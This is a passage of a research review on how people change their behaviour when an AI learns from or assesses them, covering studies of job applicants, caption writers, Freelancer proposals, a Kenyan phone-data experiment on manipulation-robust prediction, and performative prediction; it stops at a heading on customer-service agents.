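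In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan compared a robot that mistakes a teacher for someone just doing the task with a robot that makes the opposite mistake. They proved that the first mistake is no worse than the second when the person and the robot want the same outcome, so assuming that the person isn't teaching is safer if the robot may be wrong. A "literal" robot, which makes that assumption, does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher picks actions that help that robot. With a non-teacher, the literal robot does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, because its assumption is correct. Their experiments with human data supported this result.

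The proof doesn't cover the warehouse worker's detour, because Milli and Dragan assume a teacher who knows how the robot learns. The worker thought she was only showing the robot where to go, but it was also learning how to get there. If she had known, she would have walked up the middle. Literal learning is therefore safest where people understand what the system learns from their actions, and employees whose computer use is recorded may have only a vague idea. An agent that learns by plain imitation would copy the detour whatever her reason for taking it.

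### From small stakes to jobs

The experiments show convincingly that telling people their behaviour will train an AI can change what they do. They provide much weaker evidence about how large the change would be at work, or in which direction it would go.

People who give up 5 cents for the sake of fairness may not give up a day's pay. Treiman and colleagues raise this concern, citing earlier research in which people accepted unfair offers more often when more money was at stake. The ultimatum game also makes fairness an obvious concern, whereas an employee renaming a file has no comparable principle to teach. The results are more likely to apply to jobs that involve dividing things between people, such as approving refunds or allocating shifts. An employee who knows that an AI will learn from her decisions might grant a refund she would normally refuse, particularly since her employer pays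 for it.

The music experiment has the opposite limitation. Participants expected to benefit from good recommendations themselves, and within minutes. An employee may never use the agent that learns from her, and if she expects it to replace her, she has a reason to teach it badly or not at all. But employees often use the same software for years, and the larger effect among frequent listeners suggests that this could make them more inclined to steer it. That effect comes from a single experiment in which only about 200 participants were infrequent users.

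The experiment in which 61 professionals decided whether to share their expertise with humans or with AI used more realistic tasks. But it can't show whether knowing the audience changes how people describe their work, because the professionals wrote their descriptions before they learned who would use them. The OpenCUA project can't isolate the effect of knowing either, because all its recruits knew they were demonstrating tasks for a computer. Its data probably include some behaviour meant to demonstrate a task as well as complete it, but measuring how much would require recordings of similar people who didn't know.

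Even well-meant teaching could leave out something a system needs. Treiman told GovTech that people helping to train a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned only from perfect driving might be more dangerous, because stopping promptly at every yellow light could surprise the driver behind. Recordings of careful driving would still help the car learn how to drive, but it would also need recordings of ordinary traffic to predict what other drivers will do.

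Other teachers mean harm. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Unlike the ultimatum games, Tay is a known case of a deployed system learning from behaviour that people changed in order to teach it.

An employer could test how knowing that they are teaching an AI affects people's ordinary work. It could introduce an AI training programme to randomly chosen teams at different times, then compare teams that know about it with those that don't yet. It would have to record both groups in the same way and tell both that they were being recorded, or the results would include the effect of being recorded. Keeping the groups separate would be hard because employees talk to each other.

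## Job applicants and workers judged by AI

People can also change what they do because an AI will judge them, whether or not it will learn from them. Job applicants have a strong reason to want a good assessment, but they usually know little about what the AI measures. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them.

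### Describing oneself to an AI

In a pilot study on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, the researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice. One advertisement named an AI as the assessor and the other named a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). They averaged 4.41 when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a human. The researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement, so this is weak evidence by itself.

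Controlled experiments found the same shift. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on 7-point scales. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 0.41 points higher on analytical thinking and 0.62 points lower on intuition. Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

Imagined applications have no real stakes, so Goergen and colleagues also ran one with a real reward, a place in a pool of research participants. Applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 and 26. A lower total means a more analytical self-description, and 18 is an even mixture. The median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking and 18 for those who expected a person.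 This effect is small, but it appeared among applicants who had something to gain.

Nobody had told the people facing the algorithm which qualities it favoured. They seem to have relied on a common belief that AI cares about logic and not about feelings. To test this, the researchers asked some people to write down how their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. The median in that group was 20, the same as for people facing a human judge. It was 18 for people who faced the algorithm without doing the exercise. In another experiment, people wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human did.

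This is good evidence that the belief causes the behaviour. Its main weakness is that the writing exercise led many people to drop out. In the first of these experiments, 196 people left the group that had to write, compared with fewer than 30 in each of the other groups, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient. Telling applicants that an AI would screen them but a human would make the final decision also reduced the shift, by about half.

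Believing that AI is judging them can affect applicants' behaviour even when no AI is used. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played assessment games made by Equalture, a recruitment software company. The company had not told them who or what would judge them, but most suspected an algorithm. Those who suspected this more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, although the correlation was only 0.12. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, the company's software did not use AI.

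Klesse advises employers to tell applicants which criteria their AI uses. That would correct applicants' mistaken beliefs, but it would also show them which qualities to display. If a company announces that its software looks for teamwork, many applicants will present themselves as team players, whether or not they are. Formal models of strategic response deal with this problem.

When people who had faced an AI assessor returned at least four days later and faced a human one, they described themselves as less analytical again. That looks like reactivity rather than lasting change, so the experiments don't support the word "become" in De Bellis's statement, "We become what we believe AI wants to see" (University of St.Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, 2025). In the ultimatum game, by contrast, people who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour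 after the training ended.

### What the 27% figure counts

The most quoted number from Goergen and colleagues' study comes from the same two-session experiment. They supposed that an employer accepts anyone whose analytical score is above 6 out of 7, and found that 27% of all participants would pass if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. The calculation needs each person's score under both assessors, so it is presumably based on the roughly 390 people who faced both.

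Petrova (2026), in *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical*, instead describes the figure as the share of those who passed under AI who would have failed under a human. This equals the share of all applicants only if everyone passes under AI. Suppose that, of 100 applicants, 25 pass under both assessors, 27 only under AI, 8 only under a human and 40 under neither. The 27 who pass only under AI are 27% of all applicants but 52% of those who pass under AI (27 of 52). Petrova's description therefore understates the effect on the group selected.

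The 27% may still overstate the effect in a real company. People answer the same questions a little differently from one week to the next, so some would cross the cut-off by chance. An employer with ten vacancies also can't accept everyone above a cut-off. It has to rank applicants, and the top ten would change only if some raised their scores more than others. The shift was larger among younger people, which could put older applicants at a disadvantage. But age was the only one of more than a dozen characteristics to show a significant difference, so that finding could easily be a fluke.

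### Writing captions for ChatGPT or for a person

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether being judged by an AI also changes how people do paid work, which takes more effort than describing oneself as logical. They had 208 online workers each write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. Roughly half learned that ChatGPT would evaluate their captions, and the rest learned that a human would. Both groups knew that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that each caption in the top 30% for its picture would earn a $1 bonus.

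ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption out of 9, whichever evaluator its writer had expected.

| Average | Writers expecting a human | Writers expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

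The increase in length is 27.8% of a standard deviation. Almog and colleagues summarise their results as more output of lower quality, but in the table only ChatGPT's grades support the claim of lower quality. The graduate students gave slightly higher grades to people who expected ChatGPT to judge them.

The students' grades show a fall in quality only after an adjustment for length. An extra 100 characters raised a student's grade by about 1 point, so the 22 extra characters should have added about 0.22 points. The actual advantage was only 0.10, so the captions were about 0.12 points worse than others of the same length. Across the grading methods, the adjusted fall in quality is between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation.

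A company that wants to know how much care went into each line should adjust for caption length. One that simply buys captions doesn't need to, because it receives the longer captions, and human readers would probably like them about as much as the shorter ones. This is partly because the graduate students preferred captions with pasted text, which people expecting ChatGPT submitted about twice as often. Among captions without pasted text, the students' grades didn't differ detectably between the groups.

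Almog and colleagues suggest that people take more care when a human will read their work. Workers with a human evaluator said a high score would make them happier than workers evaluated by ChatGPT did (4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09). The explanation is plausible, but a survey taken after the work can't show why people worked as they did. The design rules out the possibility that people tried less hard because they expected ChatGPT to be lenient, since the same share of captions earned a bonus in both groups.

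The workers may also have misjudged their evaluators. Almog and colleagues suspect that the workers wrote less for the graduate students because they expected the students to value brevity, but the students rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

Employers have a reason to accept some loss of quality, since AI grading saves time and money. The graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. ChatGPT's grading cost $11.67 and required a day's work on a script.

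### Why effort moves to what is rewarded

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why measuring one part of a job can damage the rest. In their model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The cost to her depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂), so an hour spent on one is an hour less for the other. She earns a fixed wage plus α₁ for each unit of the first task and α₂ for each unit of the second. She will work on both only if

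α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

where C′ is the cost of a little more effort. If α₁ is higher, she can always earn more by moving effort to the first task. An employer who can't measure the second task has to set α₂ at zero, and then any reward for the first draws all her effort there.

Suppose a caption writer divides her effort between adding detail (t₁), which a program can count, and checking accuracy (t₂), which it can't. She doesn't mind the first four units of effort in total, but she dislikes each further unit more than the last, so her dislike of one more unit is C′ = t₁ + t₂ − 4. The captions are worth √(t₁ × t₂) to her employer, so they are worthless unless she does some of both.

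On a fixed wage, she supplies four units of effort and is willing to divide them as asked. If she splits them evenly, the captions are worth √(2 × 2) = 2. If the employer then pays her 2 for each unit of detail, she works until t₁ + t₂ − 4 = 2, a total of six units, and spends them all on detail. Her effort rises by half, but the value of the captions falls to √(6 × 0) = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The same could happen wherever software scores one part of a job more easily than another, as when it grades customer-service calls.

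Real workers rarely abandon a task completely, because they take some pride in it or fear being caught. The caption experiment also differs from the model because both groups had the same criteria and the same chance of a bonus. If Almog and colleagues are right, a human reader provides an extra, unpaid reward for care, and replacing the reader with ChatGPT removes it. Goergen and colleagues' ranking task is closer to the model, because moving "logical" up the list moves something else down. The applicants guessed the values of α and acted on their guess.

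### Cover letters after ChatGPT

AI can also weaken the record by doing the applicant's part of the work. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal, like a brief cover letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. An AI model scored more than half of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they engaged with the particular job. Proposals that a worker had largely copied from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring.

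Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67. Among hired workers, each extra point was associated with about a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. By the spring of 2024, the same one-standard-deviation increase was worth only as much as a $14.85 price cut, and a hired worker's score no longer predicted how the job would turn out.

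Galdin and Silbert explain this with the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling. Something that anyone could fake can still be informative if faking it is harder for weaker candidates than for strong ones. Workers took less than a minute and a half on average to read a job description and write a suitable reply, but those who did so were more likely to do the job well. In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes a tailored proposal at the click of a button. Proposals written with it had an average score of 11.88, compared with 5.16 for proposals written before ChatGPT.

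Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates from a model of the market before ChatGPT, not counts of people who lost work.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) provides a partial check, using 5.8 million applications on the same platform from the months around the tool's launch. The correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, because employers could not tell which proposals had used it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages.

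This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the simulation predicted that the overall hiring rate would fall by only about 1.5%, and Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of the people who got the jobs. However, the simulation also predicted a 5% fall in wages, which did not appear in the tool's first five months.

Workers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to do the job well, even though tailoring no longer revealed that effort. Cui and colleagues found that people who spent longer editing the tool's draft received more job offers. The platform's record of clicks may now contain information about workers that their letters no longer provide.

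### From applications to training data

None of these studies trained a hiring or evaluation model on the records it examined, and no known study has tracked altered applications into the training of a later model. But the records are the kind such a model needs, because each pairs an application or a piece of work with the decision, grade or rating it received.

Galdin and Silbert considered scoring proposals with a model trained on applications that succeeded before ChatGPT, but decided against it because the features that predicted success depended on how the market worked at the time. Their results show how wrong such a model could be. The tool's proposals scored 6.72 points higher than the earlier average. In the old data, each point went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of earning five stars, so a simple model trained on that data would rate the writers of these proposals about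 12 percentage points more likely to earn five stars, although the later data show no such advantage.

Training on newer decisions would avoid that mistake, but the model would then learn from employers who had started relying on reputation, so it would favour established workers. Newcomers whom nobody hired would have no ratings, so the next round of data would contain little evidence that any of them were good, and a model trained on it would favour established workers again.

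Applicants' beliefs about hiring software could come true if the software is trained on decisions about applicants who acted on them. Suppose a company's software gives no weight to analytical self-descriptions, but candidates who prepare thoroughly assume that it does and stress their logic. Their preparation also helps them do better in the rest of the assessment, so the company hires them. A model trained on those decisions would associate analytical self-descriptions with success and begin to give weight to them. This would be what MacKenzie calls Barnesian performativity, because applicants acting on their theory of the software would have made the software more like the theory.

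Captions enter training data more directly, because companies pay people to write them for machine-learning models. A model trained on captions by people who expected ChatGPT to judge them would learn from longer descriptions. A fifth of these would contain pasted text, some of it probably written by a chatbot.

Public code may be the record most exposed to this. In February 2025 GitHub introduced an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes before a human decides whether to accept them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc found in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) that people at first submitted more changes to projects that adopted it, then fewer and smaller ones, while automated accounts submitted more and larger ones. Developers train coding models on public code, so a later model could learn from this altered mixture, though the study did not examine the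 effect on any model.

### Tailoring to human judges

Goergen and colleagues' two-session experiment partly supports the objection that applicants have always tailored themselves to whoever was judging them. Participants who described themselves with no assessment in prospect had an average analytical score of 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those facing a human and 5.85 for those facing an AI. Records of human-judged applications are therefore already distorted if the baseline is how people describe themselves when nothing depends on it. But the shift from that baseline was more than twice as large with an AI (0.43 points) as with a human (0.18).

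Human judges also differ. One interviewer likes confidence and another likes modesty, and applicants guess differently about each, so some of their adjustments should cancel out in a large set of records. If most applicants share the same belief about AI, their adjustments won't cancel out.

The stronger part of the reply is that tailoring can be useful. Employers could learn something from proposals on Freelancer.com because workers had tailored them. This stopped when tailoring came to require almost no effort. Raising one's own rating from 5 to 6 on a scale of analytical thinking has never taken any effort. A developer who trains a model on applications should therefore worry less about whether people adapted to the judge than about whether adapting took any effort or skill.

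Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire more people for short trials and learn about their ability from the work itself. That would probably produce better training data than cover letters. But if an AI grades the trial, people may write for the AI, as the caption writers did.

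## Phone users in Kenya who adapted to an algorithm

Job applicants usually have to guess what hiring software rewards. In an experiment in Nairobi, the economists Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight told some people exactly what an algorithm rewarded, and paid them according to its output. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) first described the experiment. The 2025 version, retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, revised the estimates.

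The participants used their own phones and had no employer in the study, but the app logged their calls, messages and software use much as an employer might. The economists could also record the same people in weeks when nothing depended on their behaviour and vary the reward at random, both of which are hard to do in a workplace. Participants knew the app was running even in the unpaid weeks, so their baseline behaviour may differ from what they would do unobserved.

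### Earning money by looking rich

The app imitated those that offer "digital credit", small loans that lenders grant or refuse based partly on how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Lenders have good reason to worry that people will learn their rules. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the economists from lending money, so they offered rewards instead.

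The 1,557 participants installed the app, which computed more than 1,000 measures of how they used their phones, from the timing of calls to battery levels. Each week it offered them a "challenge". In some weeks they earned a small fixed sum whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. (A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.)

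In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as high earners. Other versions rewarded them for looking intelligent or married. Some people learned only which trait the app was predicting, while others also saw the payment formula, for example 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Those who saw it could move sliders to see what different amounts of calling and texting would earn.

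### How far each behaviour moved

The weeks that paid for a single behaviour showed how easily people could change it. Four examples give an idea of the range:

| Behaviour | Change per week for each cent paid (standard error) | Estimated cost of changing it, c |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 24.5 (16.1) | 0.035 |
| Weekend calls with people not in the contact list | 1.23 (0.91) | 0.81 |
| Calls made that nobody answered | 1.19 (0.83) | 1.91 |
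| People called during working hours | 0.50 (0.28) | 1.70 |

None of these four changes is clearly different from zero on its own, but a joint test across behaviours leaves almost no doubt that people responded to the payments. Paying for one behaviour could also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent about four more texts for each cent offered, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

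The costs in the last column come from a simple model. Each person has a natural level of a behaviour, x₀, and moving d units away from it costs them ½cd² in money, time or bother. The first extra text is almost free, and each further one is more of a nuisance. If every unit earns w cents, people keep going until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which happens when cd = w. Their behaviour is then

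x = x₀ + w/c

For texts, c is 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text should produce about 29 (1/0.035) extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, c is 0.48, so the same payment should produce about two extra calls. Incoming calls are harder to change than outgoing ones, and the average length of a call hardly changed.

The model fits the texts better than the unanswered calls. For unanswered calls, it implies an increase of 0.5, but the measured change was 1.2. One likely reason is that the estimation method shrinks responses towards zero to avoid mistaking noise for gaming. People also reacted less to deductions than to payments, although the model treats the two alike.

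### Unread books and strategic classification

Computer scientists call the study of rules that take this kind of response into account strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out the idea in *Strategic Classification*. Their opening example is the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy an attic full of books and never read them.

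Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" sees it and may change at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant will change to gain acceptance if doing so costs less than 2. Suppose the school wants families who naturally own more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in. If the school asks for just over 100 books, families with little more than 60 will buy enough to qualify. If it asks for 140, only families who already own more than 100 will meet the requirement, and the school will admit exactly the pupils it wanted.

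This solution is unfair to families with 120 books, who are good enough for the school but have to buy 20 they don't want. It also works only if buying books is equally hard for every family. If the rich can easily afford them, the higher bar lets in some rich families with 80 books and may keep out poor ones with 110.

Finding the best rule can also be too hard for a computer. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for some measures of how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, even getting close to the best rule is intractable, assuming, as is standard, that P and NP are different. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve, can be hard to find. The Kenyan study avoided this problem by using simple formulas with at most three behaviours.

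### Correcting the rule in advance

Phone users differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others did. When the economists also counted differences they could not explain, someone at the 90th percentile found changing twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

These differences cause most of the damage. If everyone made exactly ten extra calls, the economists could subtract ten and lose nothing. When some people make twenty extra calls and others make none, the log confuses high earners with people who are good at gaming. The corrected rule deals with this in four steps:

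1. Record how people use their phones in unpaid weeks, and ask them about their income or whatever else the rule has to guess.
2. Pay random amounts for single behaviours, and estimate from the responses how costly each one is to change and how much people differ.
3. For any possible rule, use those costs to predict what people would do if they knew it.
4. Choose the rule whose payments would come closest to the right ones, given that predicted behaviour.

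An ordinary rule skips the second and third steps. It chooses a fixed payment a and a weight w to minimise the average of (y − a − wx₀)², where y is the right payment for each person. The corrected rule minimises the average of

(y − a − w(x₀ + w/c))²

The weight appears twice because a larger reward for a behaviour also changes the behaviour.

In an invented example, one group naturally makes 10 calls a week and should receive 10, and a second group of the same size makes 20 and should receive 20. Half the people in each group never adjust their calls, and the other half add 10w calls when each call earns w. The ordinary rule, based on unpaid weeks, pays 1 per call. The corrected rule pays a fixed 4.2 plus 0.6 per call.

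| Natural calls | Adjusts? | Right payment | Ordinary rule pays | Corrected rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 10 | Yes | 10 | 20 | 13.8 |
| 20 | No | 20 | 20 | 16.2 |
| 20 | Yes | 20 | 30 | 19.8 |

The ordinary rule can't distinguish the second person from the third, because both make 20 calls. Under the corrected rule, the second makes 16 and the third still makes 20. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from 7.1 to 2.7. Offering less for each call has made the calls more informative. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this effect. The third person can reasonably complain, though, that she did nothing to mislead anyone but gets 16.2 instead of the 20 she should get, because other people game the rule.

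### The corrected rule against the ordinary one

To guess income, the ordinary method paid 0.625 cents for each call made, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The corrected rule paid slightly less for each call, 0.542 cents, and cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents. It ignored texts received and added a small deduction for evening texts, which are harder to change.

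The economists compared the two methods on several targets, including income, intelligence and marital status. The typical errors, in dollars, were:

| Conditions | Ordinary rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rewards paid, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rewards paid, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The ordinary rule looks slightly better on the unpaid records, which a developer would normally use to choose between the two rules. Once people could see the formula, the corrected rule's error was 11% lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The small advantage when the formula was secret was not significant.

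Companies often keep scoring formulas secret to prevent gaming. In this experiment, publishing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%, but replacing the secret ordinary formula with a published, corrected one raised the error by only 9%. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), reported 17% and 6%, so the exact figures depend on the analysis. Secrecy worked partly because people were bad at guessing what the formula rewarded. On average, fewer than 40% of the behaviours it covered shifted in the rewarded direction when people could not see the formula, compared with about 75% when they could.

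The evidence is weaker for any single target. For income, the corrected rule's error was 3.48 and the ordinary rule's was 3.68, a difference that could easily be chance. The economists also chose targets partly because the two methods gave noticeably different rules for them. According to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, this criterion was not in the plan they filed with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of randomised experiments. The criterion makes sense for a stress test, but the average gain would probably be smaller for targets picked at random.

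Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income. A rule based on phone use would have a typical error only about 1.5% lower than paying everyone the same amount, even if nobody gamed it. The correction kept gaming from making the rule less accurate, but it could not make phone use a good predictor of income.

The model of gaming was not very accurate either. It predicted an error of 7.78 for the ordinary rules when people could see them, but the actual error was 4.64. It was closer for the corrected rules, predicting 4.02 when the actual error was 4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding easily exploited rules, and may not need precise estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change. If so, it could be useful to people who can't run such an experiment. When the economists asked 171 experts and online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond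 to payments, their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's estimates. In simulations, rules based on these guesses were still clearly better than the ordinary rule for income, but no better for intelligence.

### Gaming and improvement

Making more phone calls does not raise anyone's income, so the participants were gaming the measure. At work, people can also raise a score by getting better at the job. Kleinberg and Raghavan study the choice between gaming and improving in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a person divides effort between activities, but here some activities only game the score. A table of numbers gives each activity's effect on the features an assessor can see, and the assessor chooses how much weight each feature gets.

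Suppose a trainee can spend an hour studying, which adds 1 point each to her test and coursework scores, or cheating on one of them, which adds 1.5 points to that score alone. If only the test counts, cheating on it raises her grade more. If her grade is the average of the two scores, studying adds 1 point and cheating adds 0.75, so she studies, even if nobody detects cheating or makes it more difficult.

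In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to a cut-off prefer manipulation, which is easier but may fail, to improvement, which is harder but certain to work. Gaming is then concentrated among the people whom the assessor most needs to tell apart. People may also misunderstand what the assessor rewards or which efforts would really help, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) includes this in its model. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an extension of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model in which improvement carries over to later rounds and gaming does not, so the assessor can encourage a wider range of good behaviour.

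The effect on training data depends on whether the work changed along with the record. A customer-service worker who raises her score by learning to solve problems also produces better examples for a model to copy. If she raises it by closing difficult cases early, a model trained on the record learns to do the same. The Kenyan correction does not distinguish between these cases, because it reduces the weight on any behaviour that some people can change more easily than others. Björkegren and colleagues leave out behaviours that affect the outcome itself. An employer using their method would first have to decide which parts of the job those are, or it might stop rewarding people for improving.

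### When a model changes the data it learns from

People may respond to a prediction without trying to game it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They treat strategic classification as a special case of this wider problem. The wider problem is similar, in mathematical form, to the performativity that MacKenzie found in finance.

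Machine learning researchers usually assume that the data come from one distribution, D, which stays fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters θ. They call a model stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data would give the same model, so a company that kept retraining would see nothing to fix.

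Suppose a model predicts how many tasks people in an office will finish each day. Without a model, they average 10. They see the prediction and treat it as a target, so each task the model predicts raises the average by 0.5:

average = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

The first model predicts 0, and people finish 10. The company retrains the model to predict 10, and people finish 15. A prediction of 15 leads to 17.5 and a prediction of 17.5 to 18.75. The numbers approach 20, where the model predicts 20 and people finish 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The prediction is then exactly right on average, but nobody could tell from its accuracy that people are doing twice as much as they did without the model.

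Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which it does, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives in the form

ε < γ/β

The three terms are:

- **ε, sensitivity.** Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. The distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
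- **γ, strong convexity.** The loss, or penalty for errors, curves upwards at least as sharply as a bowl with curvature γ. For any fixed set of data there is then a single best model, and the loss rises at an increasing rate on either side of it.
- **β, smoothness.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β when either the model or the data change by one unit.

In the office example, suppose the loss is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², where z is the number of tasks finished and θ is the prediction. Its slope is θ − z, which changes by 1 when either number changes by 1, so γ and β are both 1. Retraining therefore converges if ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5, and each round halves the remaining distance to 20. If each predicted task raised the average by 1.2 instead, the predictions would go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep rising, at least until people ran out of hours.

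A stable model may not be the best one to use. In the invented example with phone calls, retraining the ordinary rule would change its payment per call from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8, then to 0.61, until it settled near 0.68. The best payment is about 0.6. Retraining fits the rule to people's current behaviour without accounting for how a lower payment would reduce gaming. This raises the typical error only slightly here, from 2.7 to 2.8. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and best models lie close together under conditions similar to those for convergence.

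Outside those conditions, retraining can fail badly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three behaviours that people could change to different degrees. After a thousand rounds of retraining, the rule was still switching between two versions. Each version had an average squared error below 2 on the data it learned from and above 1,000 once people responded to it. The corrected rule's error was about 7 in both cases. In another simulation, based on the costs they had measured in Kenya, four rounds of retraining did almost as well as the correction, but further rounds made the results worse.

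The economists in the Kenya study did not retrain their rules on the gamed behaviour from the last part of the experiment, so this evidence about retraining comes from simulation. But they did train the corrected rule on behaviour they had paid people to change. They knew the size of each payment and had set it at random, and a company retraining on last month's logs is usually not in that position.

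### Recovering the original behaviour

The office's latest records would look the same if people had always finished 20 tasks a day and ignored the model. To tell these histories apart, the company needs data from times or people for which the model made different predictions.

The cheapest way to measure how predictions affect work is to compare old records. When the predictions were 0, 10 and 15 tasks, the averages were 10, 15 and 17.5, so the average rose by 0.5 for each additional task predicted. But faster computers could also change the averages and distort this comparison, as the layoffs could at Meta. Companies also have reason to keep these records for retraining. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proved that retraining converges in more cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest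 one.

The company could instead hide the prediction from a random group of staff and see whether they go back to finishing 10 tasks. If that is impractical, it could vary the prediction slightly, showing 18 to some people and 20 to others. The two groups would finish an average of 19 and 20 tasks, so each additional predicted task would raise the average by 0.5. Subtracting the effect of a prediction of 20 gives 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10, the average without the model.

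The 2026 appendix shows how to do this with phone data when a rule is already in use and people have already adapted to it. The method requires random variation in the reward for each behaviour, but it doesn't require following people for long. When Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly drew a single paid week for each participant and averaged the results, the estimated costs had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full data. However, they warn that working backwards depends more on the model's assumptions than observing unrewarded behaviour does. In the office example, the estimate of the original average depends on the measured effect, so it would be 12 or 8 if chance made that effect 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5.

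The small random changes also measure only how people respond now. Suppose that after a year the staff have got used to the faster pace, and each extra predicted task now leads them to do only 0.2 more. The same calculation gives 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 16, the number of tasks they would do next week if the prediction disappeared. The six tasks above the original 10 are a lasting change, which can be seen only by comparison with the old records or with a similar office that never had the model.

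## Customer-service agents who work with suggestions learned from colleagues

A large American software company has run a loop much like those studied in research on performative prediction. In 2020 it began giving its customer-service agents an AI tool that suggests replies while they chat with customers. The tool had learned from earlier chats at the company, and the chats it helped to write could then train its next version. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies the tool's introduction using data on 5,172 agents and about three million chats.

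### Training on the best agents' chats

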